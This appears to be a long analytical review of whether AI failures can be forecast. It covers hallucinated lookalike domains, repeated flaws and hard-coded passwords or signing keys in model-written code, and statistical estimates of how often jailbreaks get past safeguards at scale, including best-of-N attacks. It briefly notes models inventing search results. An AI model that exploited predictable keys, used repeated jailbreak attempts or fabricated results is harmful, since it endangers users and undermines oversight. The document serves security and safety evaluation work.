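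Many alerts from a watchlist of brand names are likely to be harmless, because companies buy domains that resemble their own. Google owns google2.com, for example. When Mashood and Nabeel asked models whether a given domain belonged to a brand, the models recognized at most 26% of the brands' own domains from memory. Access to registration records raised this to between 67% and 80%, depending on the model, so a fifth or more of the brands' own domains would still be treated as suspicious. Unit 42 also checks ownership but doesn't report how often the check is wrong.

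Palo Alto Networks also has a commercial interest in the result. *How AI Hallucinations Create New Security Risks for Users*, a post by Singh, one of the company's product managers, advertises "Advanced Phantom Squatting Detectors" as part of the company's web filter. That interest doesn't make the cases false, and Unit 42 published file fingerprints that let other researchers look up the Montana Empire software and the fake postal app. But the company chose which cases to publish, so the missing hit rate matters more.

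### Would a list of common words have worked as well?

People were combining brand names with ordinary words in web domains long before chatbots existed, a practice researchers call combosquatting. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Kintis, Miramirkhani and colleagues, 2017), the largest study of it, searched almost six years of internet records and found 2.7 million such domains for 268 popular trademarks. They were about 100 times as common as domains based on misspellings. Only about 21,000 of them appeared in the researchers' collections of malicious domains.

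Unit 42 hides the brand names in its cases, but five of the six domains have visible, familiar endings: "-login", "business", "-es", "empresas" (Spanish for "companies") and "post-app". In the 2017 study, "login" was already among the ten most frequent additions to the names of social networks and file-sharing services, and "business" was among the ten for telecom and energy companies. Four in ten of the study's domains added just one word or fragment to the trademark.

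Unit 42 could answer that a plain list would never be complete. Kintis and colleagues point out that misspellings can be listed exhaustively, whereas an attacker can attach any words to a brand. A model might help by picking the combinations that sound right for a particular company. This is plausible and testable. The watchlist has 250,000 names for 913 brands, or about 274 per brand. Researchers could make a second list of the same size from the most common words, start watching both on the same day, and count how many names on each list attackers go on to use. The names that appear on only one list would be the most informative.

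Unit 42 does not report this comparison, although its company has long had something close to the second list. Unit 42's *Cybersquatting* describes a system that generates variations on popular domains, including combinations with common words, and looks for them among new registrations. It found 13,857 lookalike domains registered in December 2019, about 450 a day, and classed roughly 19% as malicious. Running that system on the 2026 registrations would have shown how many of the six domains it also caught.

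Without a comparison, it's hard to rule out coincidence. In *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains*, Mashood and Nabeel (2026) examined domains that at least five security scanners had flagged and that first appeared between January and May 2026 on VirusTotal, a service that collects the verdicts of many scanners. They judged that attackers had created 1.36 million of these domains, of which 114,034, or about 755 a day, contained a brand name. These covered 2,569 brands, with WhatsApp alone accounting for 19,511 domains. The count is rough because a short brand name can appear inside an unrelated word. Even so, if attackers register brand lookalikes at this rate, a list with hundreds of obvious names per brand should produce a few matches within months, no matter who or what wrote it.

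Even a perfect watchlist of brand lookalikes would miss most malicious domains. In the same data, the 114,034 domains were only 8.4% of those the attackers had created. The share is probably higher for phishing alone. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) found brand names in 35.9% of the phishing domains it studied, but that figure includes names in subdomains, which an attacker can add without registering a new domain.

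### Did anyone get the domains from a model?

Unit 42 says attackers are exploiting models' hallucinations by registering the domains that models invent. This is true of a particular case only if the attacker found the domain by asking a model, or at least hoped that models would send victims to it. Unit 42's report contains no direct evidence of either.

The Montana Empire case comes closest to showing an attacker taking a phishing domain from a model's answer. The attacker used an AI coding assistant, and Unit 42 concludes that the attacker and its own system arrived at the domain "via the same mechanism". However, the report describes the assistant copying web pages and writing code, not suggesting a domain. Unit 42 has seen session logs, so it may be able to check whether the domain first appears in the assistant's output or in the attacker's input. If the assistant proposed it, this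 would be the first documented case in this study.

Unit 42 argues that the models can't have learned the names from the attacks, because both models came out before anyone registered the malicious domains. This is convincing for the two postal domains and the two betting domains, so the models' predictions of those names were genuine forecasts. They don't show that the attackers asked a model, because the attackers could have thought of the same names independently.

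The argument is weaker for the two banks. Somebody had registered the European bank's domain before, so a model might have learned the name then. The attacker registered the Emirati bank's domain on April 1, 2025, before the lite-class model's release in June, so the claim about timing is wrong for that model. Its training text may still have ended too early to include the site, but we can't tell from the release date.

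Unit 42 reads the Emirati case as "historical validation" because a model independently produced the same name that an attacker had chosen 11 months earlier. That reading seems right. The attacker can't have got the name from the lite-class model, which wasn't out yet, and is unlikely to have got it from the other model, which came out that same month. The case is therefore good evidence that models produce names that attackers also choose, and equally good evidence that attackers can find these names without the models. Adding "business" to a bank's name is an obvious way to impersonate its service for companies, and a list of common words would have included "business". The case failed as a forecast because the phishing campaign had been running for almost a year when the models produced the domain.

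The claim that attackers have exploited hallucinated domains has nonetheless spread. The OECD's *AI-Hallucinated Domains Enable New Cyberattacks via Phantom Squatting*, an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor that doesn't represent the organization's official views, says that hallucinations contributed directly to harm that has already occurred. Its evidence is that attackers have built and used phishing kits. This shows that the phishing was real, but not that hallucinations led victims to it, because the kits would have worked just as well on people who clicked a link in an email.

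Unit 42 also does not show that any victim came through a chatbot. It counts no victims and reports no visits from AI assistants. Kintis and colleagues note that attackers who use combosquatting normally have to send people a link, because nobody types the extra words by accident. A model could supply the link instead, but Unit 42's example prompts for the Montana Empire domain make this look doubtful. They are about a test system for payments, a dashboard for administrators and a page for updating billing details. The fake site was aimed at shoppers, who might want only the last of these.

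People follow some of the wrong links that AI assistants give them. *New Study*, by the marketing software company Ahrefs, found that 0.43% of the addresses people reached from AI assistants led to missing pages, compared with 0.15% for Google. These pages were missing from existing websites, so the figures don't measure how often people try to visit domains that don't exist. Researchers could measure that by adapting Lanyado's experiment with a harmless package. They could register some domains that models had invented and equally plausible ones that no model had produced, put a harmless page on each, and count the visitors who arrive from AI assistants.

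### How much of the warning could a defender use?

The 51-day lead time can overstate the useful warning, because on February 18 the postal service's domain was one name among tens or hundreds of thousands, and nothing published suggests that Unit 42 could tell it would be used before the others. A web filter could use the full 51 days by blocking the whole list in advance. This would do little harm while the domains don't exist, but the filter would have to unblock any that a brand started using. Without such blocking, the useful warning begins only when the domain is registered, as for the bank in the earlier example.

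Unit 42 says that the domains it observed went from registration to malicious content within hours, and that the Montana Empire attacker had the phishing software ready beforehand. A defender alerted as soon as that attacker's domain was registered would have had hours, rather than 23 days, to act before the first victim could arrive.

Even a few hours of warning can still be useful, because waiting for scanners to detect a domain usually takes longer. In the 2026 data from Mashood and Nabeel, the median time from a domain's registration to its first detection was 60 days. Scanners caught 7.4% of the domains within one day and about 30% within a week. Some of the others may have been unused for part of the time before detection, so the median may overstate how long victims were exposed.

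However, a defender can get an alert on the day of registration without a language model. In 2019, Palo Alto Networks was already running a system that compared new registrations with variations on brand names. The company reported that 55% of the malicious or high-risk domains it found had not been flagged by any scanner on VirusTotal, even after a ten-day wait. Such a system would probably have caught the five partly visible domains in Unit 42's table, since each appears to be a brand name followed by an ordinary word or abbreviation. A model's forecasts would add warning only for names that this kind of matching misses, and Unit 42 hasn't shown that any of its cases involved such a name.

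## Can a model's unsafe code predict the flaws in software built with it?

Anyone can check whether someone has registered a predicted name. Flaws in a website's code are harder to check because owners usually keep the code private. The main attempt to predict these flaws from a model's habits had some success, but the researchers tested only programs they had generated themselves and counted a forecast as successful if at least one guess was right.

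### How often models write insecure code

*Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) was the first paper to measure insecure code suggestions, using GitHub Copilot, an early code-completion assistant. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 40% of Copilot's suggestions were vulnerable in situations where security mattered.

Wu and colleagues also tested six current coding agents. They took 150 known vulnerabilities from real projects, removed the affected code, and asked each agent to write a replacement from a description that didn't mention security. They made three tasks from each vulnerability, asking the agent to write a function, a whole file, and a larger part of the project. Hidden tests checked whether the code worked and whether an attack on the running program succeeded. Depending on the agent, the code worked in 73.6% to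 91.3% of the 450 tasks, but it both worked and withstood the attack in only 16.4% to 25.1%, with Claude Fable 5 doing best.

Every task came from a place where the original code had a vulnerability, and for most of them the researchers favored vulnerabilities with large fixes in large projects. The three-quarters rate of insecure code therefore doesn't apply to AI-written code in general.

Even if a model often writes insecure code, its flaws are predictable only if it repeats the same flaw for the same feature. The benchmark offers some signs of this repetition. Security experts reviewed 20 failures from each agent and found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 often reproduced a project's original code from memory, including the flaw. But each agent attempted each task only once, so the benchmark can't show how often a model would repeat a particular flaw.

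### Guessing flaws from visible features

Kordonsky and colleagues studied repetition directly by having six models write 1,050 programs. Of these, 900 were web applications of five types: online shops, internal business tools, social media sites, blogs and dashboards. The other 150 were smaller programs from a second collection. Two scanners, CodeQL and Semgrep, then searched the code for known insecure patterns.

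The researchers made a lookup table for each model from 125 of its web applications and kept 25 others for testing. The table matches a new website's visible features, such as a login form or a file upload, to a list of likely flaws, on average about five kinds with CodeQL and eight with Semgrep.

The paper scores these lists in three ways. **Success** is the share of programs for which at least one flaw on the list matched a scanner finding. **Coverage** is the share of a program's findings that were on the list, and **precision** is the share of the list that matched a finding, both averaged over programs. Suppose the table lists eight kinds of flaw for a website, the scanner finds two, and one of those is on the list. The forecast counts as a success, but with only 50% coverage and 12.5% precision.

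In the harder test, the researchers left one type of application out of the table and then tried to predict the flaws in programs of that type. The results below are averages over the five types.

| Model | Success, CodeQL | Success, Semgrep | Coverage, CodeQL | Coverage, Semgrep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 78.9% | 85.7% | 78.9% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.9% | 85.4% | 78.6% | 74.7% |
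| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.3% | 81.0% | 71.3% | 74.1% |
| Composer | 75.1% | 80.7% | 66.3% | 80.0% |
| Grok | 75.0% | 73.9% | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.1% | 69.6% | 57.1% | 60.4% |

The paper's summary gives the best of these results, 85.67% success and 84.97% coverage, both from Claude 4.5 Opus with Semgrep. The six models averaged 79% success and 73% coverage with that scanner.

Precision was much lower. It was highest for Gemini 3 Pro, at 54.4%, followed by GPT-5.2 at 36.2%. Claude 4.5 Opus therefore had a precision of at most 36.2%, so on average at least 63.8% of the flaws on its lists did not match anything the scanner had found.

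The high coverage is also less impressive than it looks. With CodeQL, coverage equals success for three of the models, so whenever the table correctly predicted one of a program's findings, it predicted all of them. The simplest explanation is that CodeQL usually found only one kind of flaw in each program.

### Why one correct guess is a weak test

A long enough list of guesses will usually contain a correct one. If each of eight independent guesses has a 20% chance of being right, at least one will be right 83% of the time (1 − 0.8⁸).

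Some flaws are also so common that a forecaster could name them without looking at the website. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) found that two kinds of flaw made up 59% of the vulnerabilities in its sample. One was exposing internal information, mostly by leaving debugging on or showing visitors detailed error messages, and the other was careless handling of passwords and keys. In the Java code examined by *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026), the top two kinds made up about 70%. The lookup tables contain generic guesses too. The table for Claude 4.5 Opus lists the same flaw, a missing limit on how many requests a visitor can send, for 15 of its 22 features.

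Kordonsky and colleagues compared their tables with lists of the same length drawn at random from the flaws the tables could contain. On new programs of types the tables covered, the tables succeeded 69.4% of the time with CodeQL and 72.5% with Semgrep, against about 10% and 20% for the random lists. This shows that the tables contain real information. But a competent attacker would start with the most common flaws rather than guess at random, and the paper doesn't compare its tables with a list of the most common flaws.

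Two of its other tests help a little. The first removed the three most common Semgrep flaws from both the predictions and the findings. The tables still succeeded 63.6% of the time, compared with 18.3% for random lists, so they must predict more than those three flaws. But a generic list could also include the fourth and fifth most common flaws.

In the second test, they looked up each program in the table for a model that had not written it. With Semgrep, coverage fell by 16.4 points, to about 74% of what the correct model's table achieved. Knowing which model wrote a program therefore helps, but an attacker who guessed wrong would lose only about a quarter of the coverage. Much of what the tables predict seems to be common to all six models, so one general list of flaws in AI-written websites might do nearly as well.

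The success rates also seem to leave out some of the 150 test programs. The margins of error in the paper fit a sample of about 98 programs for CodeQL and 120 for Semgrep. The scanner probably found nothing in the others. If so, at least one guess from the tables was correct for about 45% of all 150 programs with CodeQL and 58% with Semgrep.

### How stable are the flaws?

The researchers also measured repetition without the tables. They gave each model five wordings of the same request and counted how many combinations of a feature and a flaw appeared under more than one wording. The share ranged from 12% (Grok) to 36% (Composer), so most combinations appeared under only one wording, although the researchers say the flaws persist when a request is reworded. Counting each combination once gives a rare flaw as much weight as a common one, as it did with invented package names, so a table can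 still do well by predicting the few flaws that come up often.

According to the paper, combinations carry over from one type of application to another about 18 points more often than they recur within a type. The paper treats this as evidence that the flaws are habits of the model. But the comparison is uneven. A combination counted as recurring if it appeared in a second program of the same type, and as carrying over if it appeared anywhere in the other four types, which together had four times as many programs. Carrying over is therefore easier even if the type of application makes no difference. The success rates are better evidence for the same conclusion, because they fell by only two to four points on average when the tables left out the type being tested.

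The 150 smaller programs were a harder test because they averaged only 2.5 visible features each, compared with 8.6 for the web applications. For Claude 4.5 Opus, the average success rate on application types left out of the table was 50% with CodeQL and 83% with Semgrep.

All these programs were written from scratch, but many developers use coding agents to add to existing software. The flaws then depend partly on the existing code. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents on 20 pairs of tasks in real C and C++ projects. Both tasks in a pair required the same missing code and differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. When the similar code was insecure, the share of secure answers fell by 35.4 percentage points on average. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%.

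An outsider who knows only the model can't tell which of these situations applies, so a lookup table will probably work better for new websites than for old ones. But an attacker who finds one flaw in an older project has reason to look for copies of it. When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to explain their vulnerable code, the explanation in 76.5% of cases was that it followed similar code elsewhere in the project.

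### Scanner findings are not attacks

A scanner can flag code that nobody could exploit. Kordonsky and colleagues checked a sample of findings by hand and judged 82% of those from CodeQL and 74% of those from Semgrep to be genuine. For *Security issues in vibe-coded web applications* (2025), Invicti, which sells tools for testing websites, had various models generate 20,656 web applications and ran several code scanners on them. Its researcher then checked a few dozen of the most serious alerts and found that only a handful were real. The two checks covered different programs and alerts, so the results don't directly contradict each other.

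False alarms matter because they can be as regular as real flaws. If a model always writes login pages in a harmless way that a scanner always flags, the table will predict the alert every time, but the alert won't point to anything an attacker can exploit.

Kordonsky and colleagues tried some attacks on one website, which Grok had generated and they ran themselves. They confirmed that the site did not limit login attempts, and a local timing test showed that certain input could make its search function hang for more than six seconds. They could not confirm a third predicted flaw because the site's database wasn't running.

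The study tested no websites in public use, so there were no real attacks from which to measure lead time, and its success rate isn't a hit rate in the sense used for watchlists. Measuring lead time or a hit rate would require a group of real websites known to have been built with a particular model, a forecast made at the start, and records of which flaws attackers later exploited.

### Passwords and keys that models repeat

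A predicted password can be checked without a scanner, because it either works or it doesn't. In February 2026, the security company Irregular asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a password 50 times, each time in a new conversation. Irregular's *Vibe Password Generation* reports that the model gave only 30 different answers, and that one 16-character password came up 18 times. At the model's highest temperature setting, the same password still came up twice in ten attempts.

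Password strength is usually measured in bits of entropy, where each extra bit doubles the number of guesses an attacker needs. A random 16-character password would have about 98 bits. Irregular estimated 27 bits for the passwords from Claude Opus 4.6, or about 134 million guesses, and 20 bits for one from GPT-5.2, or about a million. Even 27 bits overstates the strength of the Claude Opus 4.6 passwords, because an attacker who had seen the list would try the most common password first and be right on that guess in 18 of the 50 cases.

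Coding agents sometimes write such passwords into a program without being asked, for instance while setting up a database, and the developer may never notice. An agent can avoid the problem by running an ordinary random generator. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 usually did so when asked to "generate" a password, but it made up its own when asked to "suggest" one.

Some of these passwords have reached public code. Irregular searched GitHub for fragments typical of Claude and Gemini passwords and found dozens of matches. In a larger search, GitGuardian, which looks for leaked secrets, collected 200 passwords from each of 40 models, built statistical profiles of them, and compared the profiles with 34 million passwords that had appeared on GitHub between November 2025 and March 2026. It classified about 28,000 (0.08%) as written by a model, including some in database connection settings, and concluded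 that the problem is not widespread.

Even 28,000 may be too high. GitGuardian gives no false-positive rate for this search, and wrongly flagging one human password in 1,200 would be enough to produce about 28,000 matches. Both searches also looked mainly for typical patterns, not for exact copies of passwords a model had given before. Neither company reports that any of the passwords opened a live system.

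Invicti found the same secret keys repeated across applications, though only in applications it had generated. Many websites give a user who logs in a digital token, signed with a secret key so that the site can recognize it later. Anyone who knows the key can forge a token for any user, including an administrator. Each model repeatedly used certain keys, and one key appeared in 1,182 of the 20,656 applications (5.7%). Invicti used a predictable key to gain administrator access to one of the applications. But an attacker might find many of these keys on existing lists of weak keys, because several models used the most common one and Invicti thinks models pick up such keys from public code.

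Attackers already try some of the default usernames that models suggest. Check Point Research's *Inside GoBruteforcer* (2026) describes a network of hijacked servers that breaks into databases by guessing usernames and weak passwords. When the researchers asked two mainstream models for help setting up a database, both suggested usernames like those the attackers were trying. The report's summary names the mass reuse of AI-generated setup examples as one of two causes of the current attacks.

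The Check Point Research report doesn't establish that a model's unsafe code can predict flaws in software built with it. Most of the usernames had been in tutorials for years, so the models may have produced them only because people were already using them. Check Point Research doesn't think the attackers are specifically targeting servers set up with AI. The researchers also queried the models after seeing the attacks, so they weren't forecasting them.

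### What a developer could do before release

The developer of a coding model can look for repeated flaws in the code the model writes before anyone outside the company can query the model. Because the developer can read that code, it doesn't have to guess the flaws from visible features. Kordonsky and colleagues spent only $419 on their main set of 900 applications, and their tables stopped improving after about 20 programs.

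They suggest that developers use the results to build tests for sensitive features such as logins, uploads and payments, and run these tests on each new version of a model. Developers could also have the model's code for those features checked or rewritten before users receive it.

Some repeated flaws have simple fixes. Irregular recommends that agents always get passwords from a proper random generator, which would remove the pattern. The largest group of flaws in *Security of LLM-generated Code* made up 38.3% of the total, and switching debugging off by default and hiding detailed error messages would address most of that group.

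Changing a model's default behavior would not fix every flaw. Wu and colleagues reran their benchmark on four of the agents with one added sentence asking for secure code. The share of tasks with working and secure code rose from 24.7% to 46.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and by about 16 or 17 percentage points for two other agents, but by only one point for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The reminder barely helped with flaws that depend on how people will use the software, such as which data a website should withhold from a visitor. A model's developer would have to find those flaws and train against them separately.

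The model could also review its own work. In the study by Sun and colleagues, agents found the flaw in 69.9% of cases when asked to check code they had just written. The test included only code known to be vulnerable, so a developer would still have to measure how often the review raises false alarms on secure code.

A developer that trains a model against a scanner needs a different test to judge the result, because the model may learn to avoid the scanner's alerts without fixing the flaws. Wu and colleagues found that code could pass some existing security tests just by including particular comments. They replaced those tests with attacks on the running program.

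## Can a small test predict how often safeguards will fail at scale?

Some failures are too rare to appear in a safety test, which usually contains hundreds or thousands of queries. But ChatGPT reportedly receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026). At that volume, a failure that occurs once in a million messages would occur about 2,500 times a day.

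If every query has the same chance p of producing a failure, the chance of at least one failure in n queries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in a million, a million queries would produce one failure on average, but there would be a 37% chance of seeing none. A developer who wanted a 95% chance of seeing at least one would need about three million queries. Measuring the failure rate takes more queries than observing a single failure. Liu and colleagues estimate that reliably measuring the rate of a one-in-100,000 event takes around a million samples, which would contain about ten failures.

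### Extrapolating from the worst queries

In February 2025, Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published a method for predicting rare failures from a small test. In an ordinary test, a jailbreak attempt that the model refuses 99,999 times in 100,000 looks the same as one that it would always refuse. Their method can distinguish the two even if neither succeeds during the test, because it measures each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the query produces the harmful output. It then uses the highest probabilities in the test to predict the highest probability among many more queries.

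Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. In a test of 1,000 queries, Q(1,000) is roughly the highest score and Q(100) roughly the tenth highest. Jones and colleagues found that the negative logarithm of Q(n) falls approximately as a power of n:

−log Q(n) ≈ C · n^(−b)

The constants C and b depend on the model and the kind of query. For a given model and kind of query, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log Q(n) by the same fraction.

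Suppose the top 1-in-100 query succeeds once in a million tries and the top 1-in-1,000 query once in 10,000. The negative base-10 logarithms of these probabilities are 6 and 4, so ten times as many queries reduced the figure by a third. If the same pattern holds, the figure falls to 2.67 at 10,000 queries, a probability of about 0.2%, and to 1.78 at 100,000 queries, or about 1.7%. A developer who had tested 1,000 queries, and had probably seen no failures, would forecast that the worst of 100,000 queries succeeds about once in 60 tries.

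The method takes logarithms, which turn the power law into a straight line, and fits that line to the ten highest scores. The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern. They support this choice with an analogy to how language models improve during training, which makes the assumption plausible but doesn't prove it.

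With so few points, small errors can change the forecast. In the example, halving the measured probability of the 1-in-1,000 query would lower the forecast from 1.7% to 0.6%, and doubling it would raise the forecast to 3.9%.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues tested the method on models from 2024, mainly Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the base versions of both. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, another model wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out harmful information. The researchers made forecasts from small samples of these queries and compared the forecasts with the highest elicitation probability in separate, larger samples.

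Of the forecasts that used 900 queries to predict results for 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, including tests of only 100 queries, 72% were that close.

Across settings, the forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of them were off by no more than one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 on average, a factor of about 3,000. But the average absolute error was below two percentage points, so most of the probabilities must have been tiny.

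The method, which fitted a line to the highest scores, did better than a simpler baseline that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The baseline's average error was 2.4 orders of magnitude, and it underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method. This second difference matters more to a developer than the average error, because an underestimate could lead it to release an unsafe model.

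Most of these experiments measured the probability that the model would write one particular sentence, which can be calculated without sampling any answers. They did not measure whether the model gave useful instructions, and the same information in different words didn't count. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers per query and counted those that contained a key term. Forecasts of the worst query's probability of producing the term were off by 17 percentage points on average, and in 75% of cases they correctly predicted whether it would exceed one half. An answer that contains a key term isn't necessarily useful, but this measure is closer to what a developer needs to know.

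The simulated deployments were at most about a thousand times as large as the tests, but a day of ChatGPT traffic is more than a million times as large as a test of 1,000 queries. Jones and colleagues expect the same line to extend that far. In the example above, the forecast would be a 45% chance of success for the worst of a billion queries. Nobody has checked such a forecast against a billion real queries, and doing so would be extremely expensive.

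### Measuring failures that almost never happen

The method needs good elicitation probabilities, which later work has made easier to measure. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) criticize Jones and colleagues for relying on handmade stand-ins such as the fixed sentence. They sent 313 harmful requests, none containing a jailbreak, to five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B gave one answer per request, each answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 answers per request, Llama had answered 74.0% of the requests harmfully at least once, and Qwen 63.9%.

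Collecting 10,000 answers to every request takes too much computation for routine use. Angell and colleagues instead sample from a deliberately unsafe copy of the model, which produces harmful answers far more often, and weight each answer to correct for the difference. If the copy is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 answers, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Liu and colleagues leave the model unchanged. They pause it partway through many answers, drop some of the harmless ones, and continue the most worrying ones several times, again weighting the results to keep the estimate unbiased.

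Both methods use the model's internal workings, which gives the developer of a closed model an advantage over outsiders.

Outsiders can still repeat a query and count the failures. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) tested four models on about 90 risky prompts, repeating each up to 100 times. Multiplying a model's failure rate by the expected number of queries gives the expected number of failures. Broadwater reports that models with similar scores in shallow tests can differ more under repetition, although the shallow scores already ranged from about 0.77 to 0.99 out of 1.

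The results also depend heavily on what counts as a failure:

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B, per 100,000 answers | GPT-OSS-20B, per 100,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5,361 | 1,262 |
| Harmful answers and other failures to refuse | 19,504 | 1,715 |
| All of these, plus gibberish | 19,504 | 7,821 |

Gemma's failure rate is 4, 11 or 2.5 times that of GPT-OSS, depending on how failure is defined. All the figures apply to prompts like the 90 in the test, so they would greatly overstate the failures in ordinary traffic. The 9,000 answers from each model give a precise failure rate for those 90 prompts, but they are little help in estimating the rate for prompts worded differently. When Angell and colleagues had a model reword harmful requests without trying to make them more effective, the probability of a harmful answer sometimes changed by several orders of magnitude.

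They also report that estimates from 30% of these reworded requests predicted the worst cases among the other 70%. That is easier than forecasting a real deployment, which handles far more than twice as many requests as the test used to predict it. The random split probably also put versions of the same request in both groups, which would make prediction easier.

An attacker can keep trying until something works, so a developer may want to know how many harmful requests would succeed after 1,000 attempts each. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, predict this from 100 attempts. If S(n) is the share of requests that have succeeded at least once after n attempts, their estimate for a larger number N is

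S(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − S(n)) · (n/N)^α

The exponent α, estimated from the same attempts, is small when many requests are very hard to get through. If 60% of requests have succeeded after 100 attempts, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 84% with α at 0.4 and 75% with α at 0.2.

The predictions were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a naive baseline. The success rate on the first attempt is a poor guide to the success rate after repeated attempts. Feng and colleagues tried two attack methods on GPT-4.1-mini, and the one that did worse with a single attempt had overtaken the other by the fifteenth.

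### When the worst queries don't follow the line

In a summary for general readers, Jones and colleagues compare their forecast to predicting a lake's temperature at depth from a few shallow measurements. But many lakes have a layer where the temperature drops sharply, and measurements taken above that layer won't reveal it.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, state that the forecast assumes the line stays straight up to the size of the deployment and the test includes the most dangerous kinds of query. In their example, a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards makes up one in 100 million of the prompts the model receives. A test of a million prompts has only a 1% chance of containing it, while a deployment of ten billion would contain about 100. If the test misses that kind of prompt, measuring the others more precisely won't correct the forecast.

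They then tested the method on eleven open models, using real prompts marked as toxic in a public collection of chatbot conversations. The risk score was the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. Forecasts from 44 prompts were too low for all eleven models, by factors of 5 to 246, and by more than a factor of ten for nine of them. Larger models were not consistently easier to forecast.

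These results show that the method can fail badly on real prompts, but not how often it does. Each factor comes from the deployment size at which that model's forecast was worst, and the test used only 44 prompts, less than half as many as the smallest test that Jones and colleagues used. An offensive first word is also a poor proxy for a harmful answer.

Larger tests can produce forecasts that are too high. In a separate experiment with one of the models, Qwen3-0.6B, Schwarzer and Niekum used a similar score and forecast the worst case among ten times as many prompts as they had tested. On average, the forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000, and clearly too high with 25,000. Forecasts for most of the other scores they tried, such as the length of the reply, were also too high with 5,000 prompts. A forecast can therefore be too high or too low, and a developer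 may not be able to tell which from the test alone.

Some error would remain even if the line were perfectly straight. The method treats the highest of 1,000 test scores as roughly a one-in-1,000 event, but by chance that score may be much rarer. Schwarzer and Niekum show that this raises forecasts on average when the line is fitted to the top ten scores, which may help explain why Jones and colleagues underestimated the risk only 34% of the time.

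Small samples can also mislead researchers about the shape of the tail, meaning how quickly the highest scores thin out. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) added random noise to a model's input and found a large change in the tail's shape with 2,000 prompts, but the change was about 30 times smaller with 30,000. A standard check of the curve's fit to the 2,000-prompt data had not revealed the problem. After Zhou corrected for the toxicity score's upper limit of 1, the tails of four open models were close to the Gumbel pattern. This result gives Jones and colleagues some support, but it is indirect because Zhou scored the toxicity of one answer per prompt and did not measure elicitation probabilities.

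Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model to make the forecast more accurate. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of queries into a small test and a simulated deployment, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60 on passwords it had not trained on. On the real toxic prompts, the first attempts left the models unable to reply normally, but a gentler version cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well this would work on the leading models. The training also needs a large set of queries of the right kind, which a small test may not provide.

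### What if attackers change their queries?

Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study what happens when future queries differ from the test queries, and that real attackers may adjust their queries to the model. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) warns that jailbreaks can make catastrophic failures significantly more common.

A developer can't be sure that a test will predict failures at scale just because it looks like real traffic overall. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of queries can be almost identical by common statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their most dangerous queries, if the deployment is large enough. In their password game, the squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83 when they made forecasts using only the mildest family of attacks and compared them with the results for the other families.

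Research cited by Angell and colleagues shows that attackers who adapt to their target have beaten published defenses. A forecast made before such an attack exists can't include its success rate. The estimates of Feng and colleagues have the same limit, because each estimate of α applies to only one attack method, one model and one set of requests.

These methods therefore forecast how often safeguards will fail on a known kind of query, not which new jailbreak will appear. A watchlist of invented packages contains the exact names that an attacker might register, but a forecast of 1.7% for the worst of 100,000 queries doesn't identify that query.

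The rate is still useful for decisions that don't depend on the wording. A developer could use it to decide whether to delay a release, or how many refused requests to allow before suspending an account. The developer can also make the test more like real use by drawing on past conversations, as OpenAI does when it replays them with new models. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability in live traffic and updating the forecast as new queries arrive. This would eventually add a new jailbreak to the data, but only after someone had started using it, so the forecast would give no warning of the first attempts.

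## Do developers find failures before users and attackers do?

A developer has a model before anyone else does, so it can look for failures and fix them before release. Judging whether the developer finds them first requires comparing its forecasts with what happened after release. OpenAI has published such a comparison for ordinary misbehavior in ChatGPT. It also says it has found attacks before outsiders did, but it hasn't published the dates that would show this.

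### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI's forecasting method, Deployment Simulation, starts with a real ChatGPT conversation with an older model. OpenAI cuts the conversation off after one of the user's messages and has the new model write the next answer. Another model checks that answer for 20 kinds of bad behavior. Eleven are disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violence, and the other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a search. If 30 of 100,000 replayed answers contain harassment, the forecast is 30 per 100,000. After the release, OpenAI runs the same checks on real conversations.

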